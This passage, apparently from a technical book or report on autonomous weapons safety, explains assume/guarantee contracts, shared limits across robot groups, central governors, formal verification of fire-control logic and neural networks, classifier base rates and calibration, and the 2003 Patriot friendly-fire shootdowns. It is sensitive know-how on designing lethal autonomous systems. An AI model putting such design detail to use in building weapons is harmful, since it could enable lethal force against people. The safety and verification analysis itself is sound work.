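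Neither behaviour can keep limit 4 alone, because tracking doesn't know where the gun may fire and engaging doesn't hold the barrel. Together they keep it whenever the motor works. The general rule for combining contracts, when every G already includes all the runs outside its own A, is

G = G₁ ∩ G₂
A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ (M \ G)

Here M is the set of all possible runs, ∩ means "in both", ∪ means "in either", and M \ G is the set of runs outside G. The combined system meets both parts' guarantees. It needs both assumptions to hold, except in runs that the guarantees already rule out. Tracking rules out any run in which a working motor lets the barrel swing, so the combined system only has to assume that the motor works.

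Engineers can also use contracts to tell when they can replace a part without rechecking the whole system. The new part must meet a contract that assumes no more than the old part's contract and guarantees at least as much. For example, tracking software that holds the barrel within 1 degree qualifies if it also assumes only a working motor. Software that holds the barrel within 3 degrees doesn't qualify, because the weapon could then fire a round 9 degrees from the terminal.

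Combining contracts needs care when their assumptions are circular. Suppose two robots must never fire at the same time, and each has a contract to hold fire as long as the other does. If both fire at once, neither has broken its contract, because each contract applies only while the other robot holds fire.

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) shows how to allow circular assumptions safely. In its introductory example, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe outcome is that both choose 1. The team scores best when the first agent chooses 1 and the second chooses 0. If each agent may take only actions that are safe whatever the other does, both must choose 0. But if the second agent is required always to choose 0, the first can safely choose 1.

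They certify all the agents' obligations at once, before the agents start to learn:

1. The program checks that the obligations together imply the shared safety rule.
2. It lists every possible state of the agents and their surroundings, and removes those in which an agent has already broken its obligation.
3. It looks for a list of allowed actions for each agent such that every combination leads to a state still on the list. It removes any state for which it finds none.
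4. It repeats step 3 until no more states drop out.

If the starting state remains at the end, the team stays safe as long as each agent keeps to its own list. According to Adalat and colleagues, earlier methods avoided circular dependence by ranking the agents and letting each rely only on those before it.

They tested the method in six simulated environments. In one, two agents stand on plates that hold doors open while a third runs through, and the runner must always be able to get back. The runner can go in only because the other two are required to stay on their plates. In this environment and two others, no set of purely local permissions could satisfy the full safety rule. Where such permissions existed, agents using contracts earned higher rewards. *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (2026) covers contracts for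 teams whose members differ.

The guarantee relies on a finite model that captures everything relevant to safety, and on each agent having enough information to work out its own list. These conditions are far easier to meet in a small simulated world than on a battlefield. Unlike a plate-holder's partner, an armed robot's partner may also be destroyed or jammed. The robot can then no longer rely on what its contract assumed about that partner, so it needs a way to notice this and hold fire.

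### Sharing limits among several robots

A shared limit on a group of robots is harder to keep than a limit on one gun, because the robots have to communicate over links that can fail. If twenty drones may each carry out two engagements, the group may carry out forty. Orders that limit engagements, as the UN's rolling text recommends, should therefore specify whether the limit applies to each weapon or to the whole group.

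Most of the relevant research is about keeping unarmed robots from colliding. Avoiding collisions requires limits that link the robots as well as limits on each one. *MROPE* (2026) proposes a decentralised safety filter that covers both other robots and fixed obstacles. If one robot's movement physically affects another's, as when two vehicles carry the same load, a robot can't work out its own limit alone. For such cases, *Collaborative Altruistic Safety in Coupled Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) derives a safety condition for each agent that includes its neighbours' control inputs.

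Engineers then have to divide the work of keeping a shared limit. Suppose two robots are approaching each other and must brake by a combined 5 metres per second squared to avoid a collision. The heavy robot can brake at up to 1 and the light one at up to 5. An equal split requires 2.5 from each, which the heavy robot can't deliver. A split of 0.5 and 4.5 works, and leaves each robot 0.5 in reserve. Any split that adds up to 5 would prevent the collision if both robots could carry it out, but one that requires more braking than a robot can deliver leaves that robot with no permitted action.

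Sah and Keshavan (2026), in *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters*, calculate the split of responsibility between robots that leaves the worst-placed robot the largest reserve. Across 320 paired simulations, this split reduced the share of control steps with no permitted action from roughly 50% to 6.2%, and the number of runs that violated a safety limit from 118 out of 160 to 24 out of 160 (15%). Sah and Keshavan caution that their calculation covers only the present moment, so a robot with a permitted action now may have none a second later.

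When the limits conflict, the method identifies an interaction between robots that may be the cause. In 94% of 52 such conflicts, relaxing the limit on that interaction gave the robots a permitted action again. This helps find faults, but software should never relax a limit on lethal force on its own.

Another approach, described in *Auction-Based Responsibility Allocation for Scalable Decentralized Safety Filters* (2025), is to have robots bid for responsibility, so that at least one of them enforces each shared condition and none has to enforce them all. This carries a risk for weapons, because if only one robot enforces a condition and that robot is lost, the condition is no longer enforced.

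*Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems* (2025) tested agents that had to keep a minimum distance from each other, and found that violations increased with the number of agents. The problem was much harder with four agents than with three. The method also requires knowing the state of the whole system, which generally restricts it to small groups.

None of these studies involved weapons, and most of the results come from simulations. The arithmetic of shared limits is the same for armed robots, but their failure rates may differ because an enemy will jam the links and destroy robots, and those failures won't be random.

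A group of robots can keep to a shared ammunition limit when a link fails if each robot receives its rounds in advance. Suppose the group's limit is 40 rounds, which a central counter issues in blocks of 10. A robot that loses contact may fire only what is left of its block. The group can't exceed 40 however many links fail, although any rounds left with a destroyed robot are wasted. This method limits only the total number of rounds fired. A robot that has lost contact has no current information about where the others are or what they have fired at, so it should hold fire if its orders include limits that depend on either.

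### A central check behind the local limits

A governor placed after the coordination function can detect violations that local limits miss. It can check the averaged bearing before the gun fires, count rounds, record earlier shots and repeat the check at launch with fresh data. To do this, it must receive the actual response. If it receives only a list of approved proposals, it will pass the two shots at 50 and 130 degrees, and the gun will fire at their average, 90 degrees.

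The governor does not fix a bad coordination function. In the aiming case, it would block the shot at 90 degrees, but the function would output nearly the same average a moment later, and both drones could get through while the gun held fire. Engineers should therefore replace averaging with selection even when the system has a governor.

Trautman objects to such safeguards because they can override a person who knows more than the machine. In his example, a robot's operator hears a lift coming and steers straight ahead, knowing that the crowd waiting for the lift will clear. The safeguard rejects the command as unsafe, and the robot ends up caught between the crowd and the lift. The objection is weaker for a trigger, because blocking a shot doesn't move the gun to a worse position, though it may let an attack through.

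A single governor for a group of robots has to run outside most of them, and it depends on the same communication links as everything else. Each robot therefore needs its own limits on target and arc of fire, which it can check without a link, and a rule for what it may do when it receives no response from the governor.

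## Proving that the software keeps to the limits

Engineers can sometimes prove that software keeps to its limits, whether those limits are in a governor or in the behaviours. Such a proof, called formal verification, covers every input the software can receive, including those that testers wouldn't think to try.

The proof covers the decision logic, the part of the program that takes facts such as "the target is inside the zone" and returns "fire" or "hold fire". A typical proof shows that if the sensors report correctly, the processor runs the program as written and nothing else can operate the trigger, then the gun never fires within 10 degrees of the terminal. Somebody has to support these three assumptions in another way, for example by testing the radar or inspecting the wiring.

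### An exhaustive check of 32 cases

The simplest proof goes through every case. Five yes-or-no facts cover most of what the governor in Arkin's 2009 prototype needs to know:

- I: the system has identified the target
- Z: the target is inside a designated kill zone
- C: the target is near a cultural site
- H: the target is near a hospital
- O: an obligation requires the attack

Five such facts can combine in 2⁵ = 32 ways. The prototype tests I first, then the prohibitions, then the obligations. Its cultural-property prohibition has the form "identified AND near". The 2009 account gives the hospital and zone rules only in words, so this example assumes that the hospital rule has the same form and that the zone rule simply blocks any shot outside the zone. With ¬ for "not", the result is

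fire ⇔ I ∧ Z ∧ ¬(I ∧ C) ∧ ¬(I ∧ H) ∧ O

The weapon may fire in only one of the 32 cases, when the target is identified, is inside the zone and is not near a cultural site or a hospital, and an obligation requires the weapon to attack it. This is proven because the check covered all 32 cases.

If an engineer copies the constraint records into another weapon without the first test, the rule becomes

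fire ⇔ Z ∧ ¬(I ∧ C) ∧ ¬(I ∧ H) ∧ O

Five cases now permit fire, four of them at unidentified targets.

| Identified | In zone | Near cultural site | Near hospital | Attack obligated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| no | yes | no | no | yes |
| no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

In the last row, the weapon may fire at an unidentified target next to both a hospital and a cultural site, because neither prohibition applies to unidentified targets.

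Removing "identified" from the two proximity rules leaves two cases in which the weapon may fire, the correct one and one where the target is unidentified and nothing protected is nearby. A separate rule against firing at unidentified targets removes the second case. The records are then safe to copy because they no longer depend on a test elsewhere in the program.

The proof can rule out the four bad cases by assuming that O is never true when I is false, but someone then has to check that assumption against every new obligation. It may hold for the orders loaded today. An order to attack enemy convoys, for example, applies only once the system has identified an enemy convoy. But a later order to attack anything that crosses a certain line would make O true for unidentified targets as well.

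An exhaustive check would also have caught the branch missing from the 2009 listing. Adding a sixth fact, whether the search found an acceptable weapon and release position, makes 64 cases. Only one should permit fire, but the printed listing permits it in two.

Each additional fact doubles the number of cases.

| Yes-or-no facts | Cases | Time at a million cases per second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 32 millionths of a second |
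| 20 | about 1 million | 1 second |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | 18 minutes |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 13 days |
| 50 | about 1.1 quadrillion | 36 years |

Programs called SAT solvers usually avoid this growth by ruling out groups of cases together. For example, if the target is outside the zone, the other four facts don't matter, so the solver can rule out 16 of the 32 cases at once. Solvers can often handle formulas with thousands of facts this way, but some formulas still take too long to solve.

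### Checking sequences of events

A table of cases covers one decision at a time, which is not enough for a limit that depends on earlier events. Limit 6 on the airfield gun forbids a fourth engagement until the tower makes a new declaration. Suppose the software resets the engagement counter whenever the link to the tower is restored. Each decision to fire would be correct for the number in the counter, but that number could be too low, and the gun could engage a fourth time without a new declaration.

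Engineers can find such errors with a model checker. This is a program that takes a description of the system's possible states and of the steps between them, explores every state the system can reach, and looks for one that breaks a stated property. For limit 6 the property could be

□(engagements since the last declaration ≤ 3)

The symbol □ means "always". If the property fails, the checker prints the steps that led to the failure. Here it would print that the tower declares an attack, the gun engages three drones, the link drops and returns, and the gun engages a fourth drone. Testers would find this failure only if they happened to cut the link at the right moment.

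The number of possible states multiplies with each drone added. One drone on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 squares has a million possible positions, and two drones have a trillion possible combinations of positions. Engineers therefore simplify the system before they check it, and the result applies to the simplified version.

*Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, by Webster, Fisher and colleagues, models a basic control system for an unmanned aircraft and checks the model against some of the UK Civil Aviation Authority's Rules of the Air. Another option is to check the program itself, which avoids the risk that a separate model differs from the code. Java Pathfinder does this for Java programs by exploring all their possible executions.

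### Proofs about a robot's choices

The computer scientists Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher, at the University of Liverpool, used Java Pathfinder to check programs that choose between harmful options. Their paper with colleagues, *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, describes the software for a civilian unmanned aircraft. When its normal plans fail, a planner supplies new ones and labels each with the concerns it may violate, such as "do not collide with people". Each concern is ranked by how serious a violation would be. The program picks the plan with the least serious violations, comparing the worst violation in each plan first.

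In one scenario, another aircraft approaches head-on and the standard turn to the right does not shake it off. Three plans remain:

- Turning left violates the turn-right rule, which has rank 2.
- Returning to base risks a collision with an aircraft, rank 4.
- An emergency landing also risks that collision, and in addition a collision with objects on the ground and a breach of a low-flying rule.

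The program turns left and, when the intruder matches the turn, heads back to base.

In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) let the intruder appear or disappear at any point and proved four properties, one for each concern. Together, these properties mean that whenever the chosen plan violates a concern, every untried plan violates one at least as serious. Each proof covered 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds on a desktop computer. How well the method would scale to larger systems remained open. They claim that the program picks the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs", which are the facts it has stored. If a stored fact is wrong, the program may make a terrible choice even though the proof still holds.

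The proofs also left out the planner. The team wrote the plans and their labels by hand for each scenario, so the proofs don't show that a real planner would label a dangerous plan correctly.

The ranking can also be wrong. In another scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail on the runway. The paper's text ranks a collision with a crewed aircraft as the worst outcome and damage to the unmanned aircraft as the least serious, but the printed code reverses this ranking. Under the paper's definition, a program running that code would continue straight towards the crewed aircraft. The paper reports that the program turned left, so the mistake is probably only in the printed version. A proof that the program follows its own ranking would succeed with either ranking. The four properties for the intruder scenario name each concern in the intended ranking, and a similar set for the brake failure would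 have exposed the error. Engineers should therefore write the properties from the orders and the law, not from the code.

A weapon needs a stronger property than these. The aircraft may violate a concern if every available plan violates something at least as serious, but Arkin's requirement forbids certain lethal responses outright. This makes a weapon easier to verify in one respect, because it can always hold fire and the proof doesn't have to compare harms.

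### A robot, two people and a hole

Dennis and Fisher then worked with the roboticist Alan Winfield, whose earlier robot could block people's way to stop them from falling into a hole. The robot's "consequence engine" simulates each action it could take, scores the predicted harm and keeps only the least harmful actions. In trials with small robots standing in for people, the robot saved a lone stand-in every time. With two in danger, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

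*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* uses a rewritten version of the engine and replaces the laboratory floor with a five-by-five grid that has the hole in the middle. The grid is needed because the checker requires a finite number of states, and a real floor has infinitely many positions. At each step, each person has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

They proved that the robot always reaches its goal, but they could not prove that nobody falls into the hole, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person. They did prove that if the robot detects that a person is in danger and has a safe path to that person, the person never falls in.

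A second checker, which calculates probabilities, found that one person never fell in and the other fell in 71.9% of the time. This figure was high largely because the robot's first move always took it to a far corner. The results also differ greatly from those of the trials, mainly because the robot on the grid can reach any square in one step. Such a model is a poor guide to how often the real robot would fail. The failed proof was more useful because it identified a kind of situation in which the robot can't help.

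The team also checked the engine alone, without the grid. They gave it four abstract actions, each of which could have any combination of four outcomes: a human in the hole, the robot in the hole, a human in a collision, or the robot in a collision. That gives 16 combinations for each action and 65,536 for all four. They proved that the engine selects an action predicted to put a human in the hole only if the other three are predicted to do so too.

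This second result holds in any surroundings if the predictions are correct, so it is closer to what a governor needs. But the engine looks only one action ahead, so it can take a harmless step into a position from which every further step does harm. It also treats an outcome as equally bad in every context, and people have to supply its priorities. Later research has tried to relax some of these restrictions. According to *Formal Raising* (2026), Ghosh and Smith accounted for changes in the surroundings and for groups of agents, using an autonomous drone as their case study.

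### Calculating a mission's chance of success

Wheels slip and sensors make errors, so no proof can show that a robot will always reach its destination. Lyons, Arkin and colleagues worked on a way to verify how a behaviour-based robot will perform under this uncertainty in *Performance Verification for Behavior-based Robot Missions* (2015). Model checking was a poor fit because a model of the surroundings can have far too many states to check when both the program and the environment are uncertain.

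Their method has three main steps:

1. Express the controller in a process algebra, a notation for processes that can run side by side and repeat.
2. Derive equations for how the program's variables change. Some of these variables can be random, such as the error in the robot's position.
3. Treat the equations as a Bayesian network, which records how uncertain quantities depend on one another, and calculate the probabilities forward through the mission.

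Suppose, for example, that a robot drives a route in four legs, each of which adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres along the direction of travel. The variances add up, so the final error has a standard deviation of 0.6 metres (0.3 × √4). If the errors follow a normal distribution, the robot has about a 90% chance of stopping within a metre of its target. A checker that split each leg's error into 100 possible values would have to explore 100 million combinations, while the equations only update a mean and a variance after each leg.

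Lyons and colleagues tested the approach on a mission through several waypoints and on one in which the robot explored by itself. In *Automatic verification of autonomous robot missions*, O'Brien, Arkin and colleagues describe software that translates controllers automatically and gives the user a probability that the mission will meet its criteria. They report accurate results for a mission related to a biohazard search.

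A 90% chance is useful for planning a search but too low for a limit on lethal force. The method could still help engineers estimate how often a proof's assumptions will fail. The proof of limit 4, for instance, may assume that the barrel stays within 2 degrees of its approved bearing during a burst. If engineers calculate that the barrel will stray farther in one burst out of 10,000, the proof won't apply to about that share of bursts. The figure depends on their model of the errors, so they need to check it against real bursts.

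### What can be proved about neural networks

A neural network has no list of conditions to check, but tools can still prove some things about its output. The user specifies a range for each input and a condition on the output. The tool then tries either to prove that the condition holds for every input in those ranges or to find an input that breaks it.

Researchers compare such tools in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 3,618 problems on 553 networks. The table gives the best result by any one tool on four sets of problems. "Settled" means the tool either proved the property or found an input that breaks it.

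| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Property | Settled | Of these, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | the advice to turn meets set conditions over a range of flight situations | 186 of 186 | 47 |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | the certificate is valid everywhere in a bounded region | 12 of 12 | 6 |
| Indoor object recognition | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | the label stays the same after a tiny camera movement, such as 0.01 mm | 99 of 100 | 6 |
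| Image classification (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | the label stays the same after slight changes to the pixels | 160 of 200 | 33 |

The first row shows how much the tools have improved. The original checks of ACAS Xu took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled every problem in the set within the limit of about two minutes per problem.

The number of inputs can matter more than the size of the network. In another set of problems, the networks had up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, and the best tools settled 20 of 21. The best tool settled only 38 of 60 problems in a set of image classifiers that its proposer had picked to be difficult.

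Training a network so that tools can prove things about it also makes it less accurate. One of these classifiers labels 57% of its test images correctly, and a tool could prove for only 35% of all the test images that the label stays correct when every pixel changes by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255.

Whether engineers can prove that the airfield gun's network keeps to limit 3 depends on the network's inputs. If the inputs are a few numbers for the position and speed of each object, as in ACAS Xu, engineers can write the limit as ranges of those numbers. For a small network, current tools could probably determine whether "fire" never gets the highest score while an aircraft is within 300 metres of the line of fire. If the inputs are camera images, nobody can specify which of all possible images show an aircraft. A tool can prove that one image of an airliner keeps its label when the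 pixels change slightly, but an image of the same airliner from another angle needs its own proof. It is easier to put a mask on the network's output and verify the mask.

The tools themselves also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect or unsupported answer from the winner, 94 from the tool that came fourth and 955 from an unfinished newcomer. They counted none from the runner-up, Vibecheck, which its two developers had an AI coding assistant write over two months. The real number of errors could be higher, because the organisers don't normally know the right answer in advance, and a false claim of proof usually comes to light only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. In the long run, Ladner and colleagues want tools to output proofs that a separate program could check. Until then, anyone who relies on such a result for a weapon should at least repeat it with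 a second tool written by other people.

### The amount of work in each design

If each of the gun's six limits is either satisfied or not, a governor must handle 64 cases correctly, and only one of them permits fire. The number stays the same however many behaviours the gun has. Engineers also have to show that the trigger can receive commands only through the governor and that no other program can change the governor's memory. This may take longer than checking the 64 cases, because it involves the operating system and the wiring.

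With behaviour-level limits, each behaviour that can fire needs its own proof. The later version of the gun has three such behaviours, which makes 3 × 64 = 192 cases. Checking all three together, each with its own copy of the six facts, would mean 2¹⁸ = 262,144 cases, so separate proofs take less work. Engineers must also prove that the combined response stays within the limits. This proof is short if the coordination function passes on one proposal unchanged, but averaging and shared totals require the longer arguments from the previous section.

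A behaviour also contains far more code than its limits, including the code that predicts where a drone will go and decides when to fire. The proof has to show that none of this code can propose a burst that bypasses the check. If the check is the last step before the proposal leaves the behaviour, engineers can change the rest of the code without repeating that proof. With a network that has no mask, they would have to redo the proof after every round of training.

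A team that can do only one thorough proof should therefore do it for a governor. A governor makes a gap in the proofs of behaviour-level limits less dangerous.

### From the model to the machine

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes full formal verification of a complete, complex system as unrealistic, partly because some components don't work with symbols that logic can handle. Fisher wrote in workshop slides that his own method verifies "not what system does, but what it tries to do".

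The system described in a proof can differ from the actual weapon, and the differences can arise at several stages. The proofs for Winfield's laboratory robots covered a program that the team had written for the checker, not the one the robots ran. Checking the actual code avoids this problem only if the weapon runs exactly that code.

Rounding is another source of error, because many verification methods assume exact numbers but computers round them. Ladner and colleagues note that an input very close to a boundary can violate a property on one computer and satisfy it on another, so they fixed the software versions used to judge the answers. For the gun, engineers can allow for rounding by adding a small margin to the proof. If the gun must not fire with an aircraft within 300 metres, they can prove that it never fires with one within 301.

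Code that satisfies a checked property can still move the machine in a way that the property doesn't cover. *SkiNet-Sim* (2026) describes a mission in which Spot, a four-legged robot, inspects a pipe and some pressure gauges. The mission satisfied the checked property, but in some simulated runs the robot ended up facing away from the gauges. It had reached the right place from a different direction, and that determined which way it faced.

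An incorrect time stamp could do more harm with the airfield gun. Limit 3 blocks fire when the radar data are more than half a second old, and a proof that the software obeys this limit depends on the time stamp being correct. If the radar's clock is wrong and data that seem half a second old are really two seconds old, an airliner flying at 70 metres per second would be 105 metres closer than calculated, which exceeds the 55-metre margin. The rounds could then hit the airliner even though the software had followed every rule.

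The document that contains the proof should therefore also list its assumptions, each with the evidence for it and, where possible, a check that runs while the gun is in use. Part of the list for the airfield gun might look like this.

| Assumption | Evidence before use | Check during use |
|---|---|---|
| Time stamps on radar data are correct | tests against a reference clock | hold fire if two clocks disagree |
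| Only the governor can operate the trigger | inspection of the wiring and software permissions | cut power to the trigger if it moves without approval |
| The processor runs the program as written | hardware tests | hold fire if two processors give different answers |
| The barrel stays within 2 degrees of the approved bearing | measurements on a firing range | stop the burst if the angle sensor shows more |

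Simulation can supply part of the evidence for assumptions about the gun's movement or its surroundings. Fisher, Jump and their colleagues combined formal verification with flight simulation in a proof of concept for certifying unmanned aircraft.

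## How errors of perception get past the limits

A proof that a weapon keeps to its limits usually assumes that the weapon has identified the objects around it correctly. A second clock or angle sensor can't check that assumption during use. Both of Arkin's designs, the governor and the limited behaviour, depend on it because they test their constraints on the situation as the sensors report it. If s is the real situation and ŝ the reported one, c(ŝ) may be true for every constraint c while c(s) is false for one that protects somebody's life.

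Suppose the tower has declared an attack, and a piloted microlight strays inside the airfield's perimeter. The perception system identifies it as a small drone with a certainty of 0.93. The pilot filed no flight plan, so he is not on the list of expected flights. Limit 3 keeps fire away from crewed aircraft but makes an exception for anything identified as a small drone with a certainty of at least 0.9. The terminal is far from the line of fire, and the gun has time and rounds left. Limits 2 to 6 allow the shot and limit 1 requires it, so the gun kills the pilot without breaking any of them.

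Arkin and colleagues assumed that weapons would identify targets accurately, which they described in 2012 as "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations".

### Rare targets and false alarms

When real targets are rare, even an accurate classifier can be wrong about many of the objects it flags as targets. Suppose the gun's radar follows 10,000 tracks, of which 200 are attack drones. The classifier finds 99% of the drones and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. It therefore flags 198 drones and 98 other objects, so about a third of the tracks it flags are not drones.

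- Correct alarms: 200 × 0.99 = 198
- False alarms: 9,800 × 0.01 = 98

Of the 296 alarms, 98, or about a third, are false. A buyer who has read that the classifier is "99% accurate" might have expected one alarm in a hundred to be false.

The general formula is

share of alarms that are real = p·h / (p·h + (1 − p)·f)

where p is the share of tracks that are hostile (the base rate), h is the share of hostile tracks that the classifier finds, and f is the share of other tracks that it wrongly flags. The next table changes only the base rate.

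| Hostile tracks in 10,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,980 | 80 | 4% |
| 200 | 198 | 98 | 33% |
| 20 | about 20 | about 100 | 83% |
| 2 | about 2 | about 100 | 98% |

Every row describes the same classifier. The first row corresponds to a test on a range full of target drones, and one of the last two rows to an ordinary week at the airfield.

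Limits on when and where the gun may fire can help by raising the base rate. Limit 1 allows fire only after the tower has declared an attack. Suppose 180 of the 200 drones, but only 500 of the 9,800 other tracks, arrive during declared attacks. The gun then gets about 178 correct alarms and 5 false ones, so fewer than 3% are false. This works only if the tower uses its own evidence to declare attacks. If it declares one whenever the gun's classifier raises an alarm, the limit screens out no false alarms.

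### What a higher threshold buys and costs

Engineers can also raise τ, the certainty the classifier must reach before the gun may fire. If the earlier figures come from a threshold of 0.9, higher settings might give the following results for the same 10,000 tracks. The last two rows are invented.

| Threshold τ | Drones found | Drones missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
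| 0.9 | 198 | 2 | 98 | 33% |
| 0.97 | 180 | 20 | 10 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 140 | 60 | 1 | under 1% |

Raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.97 removes 88 false alarms and lets 18 more drones through, which many commanders would accept. Raising it again to 0.99 removes only 9 more false alarms and lets another 40 drones through. That is probably not worth it if the false alarms are gulls, but it may be if they are microlights.

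### When a score means what it seems to mean

The first row of that table also shows that the classifier's scores are not calibrated. Every alarm in that row has a score of at least 0.9, so at least 90% of them should be right, but only 67% are.

Scores are calibrated if they match how often the system is right, so that 80% of the cases scored 0.8 are correct. Testers can check this by collecting a few hundred tracks with scores near 0.8, finding out what each object was, and counting the drones. If only 60% were drones, the system is overconfident at that level, and engineers can correct the scale so that it reports 0.6 instead.

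A change in the base rate can make a sound calibration inaccurate. Suppose engineers calibrated the scores on a collection in which half the tracks were drones. A score of 0.9 there means odds of 9 to 1 that the object is a drone. At the airfield, where 2% of tracks are drones, the starting odds are 1 to 49 instead of 1 to 1, so the same score means odds of 9 to 49, a probability of about 16%. The score would still be 0.9, and the gun would treat the object as a target.

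Calibration also describes an average, which can hide errors about particular kinds of object. Out of 1,000 tracks that score 0.95, 950 may be drones, as calibration requires. But if the other 50 are all microlights, far more than 5% of the high scores could be wrong on the day of a flying club's rally. A classifier that gives every track at this airfield a score of 0.02 is also perfectly calibrated, but it is useless because its scores don't distinguish drones from anything else.

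With calibrated scores, a commander can work out what a threshold implies. Let h be the harm of firing at the wrong object and m the harm of letting an attack drone through. Firing has an expected harm of (1 − λ)·h and holding fire has one of λ·m, so firing does less harm only if

λ > h / (h + m)

A threshold of 0.9 therefore implies that a wrong shot is nine times as bad as a missed drone, and a threshold of 0.99 implies that it is 99 times as bad. People who choose 0.9 because it is a round number have chosen the nine-to-one ratio without discussing it. Neither ratio has any legal standing, and the calculation fails if λ is not calibrated.

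### Two checks that share a sensor

Engineers often add a second check to catch the errors of the first. If each check wrongly allows the gun to fire at 1% of protected objects, and their errors are independent, both checks will fail for 1 in 10,000 protected objects (0.01 × 0.01).

Now suppose nine tenths of each check's misses come from a sensor that both use. When the radar reports a microlight as a drone, both checks accept the report. That alone happens in 0.9% of cases, and the independent misses add almost nothing. If m is the rate at which each check misses and c is the share of misses with a common cause,

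both miss ≈ c·m + ((1 − c)·m)²

| Share of misses with a common cause | Rate at which both checks miss |
|---|---|
| none | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |
| a tenth | 0.11%, or about 1 in 900 |
| half | 0.5%, or about 1 in 200 |
| nine tenths | 0.9%, or about 1 in 110 |

If even a tenth of the misses have a common cause, the pair fails about eleven times as often as it would if the misses were independent.

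When a weapon has both a governor and behaviour-level limits, the governor usually adds little protection against misidentification, because both checks use the same class and certainty from the same perception system. The governor still catches a mistyped distance, a missing record or a bad average, but not a microlight that the perception system has classified as a drone. The governor's log won't reveal this error either, because the governor blocks nothing. An empty log is therefore evidence that the behaviours keep to their limits, but not that the weapon has identified its targets correctly.

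Engineers have to give the second check different evidence if it is to catch more errors. The engaging behaviour could use radar, while the governor requires a camera image that a separately developed program also classifies as a drone. The program should be developed separately because two networks trained on the same pictures are likely to make the same mistakes. Some common causes of error will remain. Fog hides the pilot from the camera, and if the governor's program treats a blurred shape as a drone, the second check is worthless in weather that also confuses people. The governor should therefore count a blurred image as no evidence, and the gun should hold fire.

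A second check also blocks some shots that the gun should take. If each check blocks 5% of these shots, independently of the other, the two together block nearly 10% (1 − 0.95²).

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air and missile defence system shot down two allied aircraft, killing the three people aboard. Patriot was there to stop ballistic missiles, and it could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. It had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defense secretary.

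On 22 March a British Tornado was descending on its way back to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's radar display showed it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery, and the crew fired. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists several safeguards that could have prevented this. Two of them involve identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio system in which an aircraft automatically answers a signal from the ground.

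| Safeguard | Why it did not stop the shot |
|---|---|
| Classification by flight profile | the criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were very broad, and the Tornado's descent matched them |
| Encrypted IFF (Mode 4) | the battery's equipment worked, but the Tornado's had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit did not show |
| Unencrypted IFF (Mode 1) | nobody had loaded the codes at the battery |
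| Information from other units | the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so it had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery |
| Rules of engagement | they allowed fire in self-defence at anything that met the criteria |
| The crew's own judgement | they had about a minute, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system |
| Procedure for aircraft without working IFF | the Tornado's crew did not know that theirs had failed |

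Several of the barriers in the table depended on each other. A Tornado without power for its IFF would probably have failed to answer in either mode, and the rules of engagement and the crew both relied on the classification. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that a US Central Command investigation found the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement when it shot down the Tornado.

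Patriot's criteria made matters worse by treating the lack of an IFF reply as evidence that a track was hostile, even though a friendly aircraft with a broken radio might not reply. The airfield gun can't fire when data is missing. An air defence battery can't always follow that rule, because a real missile doesn't send an IFF reply either. But a delay might have been enough here. The ministry concluded that the Tornado would probably have been reclassified if the crew had waited, because its flight path was changing.

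In the second case, on 2 April, a battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala for an Iraqi missile and reported it to a command centre, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later, a battery closer to the front made the same mistake. According to the official summary, quoted in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the reports left the operators "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". The centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The operators treated the three reports as independent, but all three stations were tracking the same aircraft with the same kind of system, and the centre had received the first battery's report before making its own judgement. The summary did not explain why anyone had mistaken a jet for a faster missile.

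The war also shows why base rates matter. The Defense Science Board counted some 41,000 coalition sorties and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles, a ratio it put at 4,000 to 1. Patriot shot down only about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 sorties, but its error rate per engagement was far too high. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army Research Laboratory study of the system's operators, reports that these shootdowns made up 2 of the 11 engagements by US units, or 18%.

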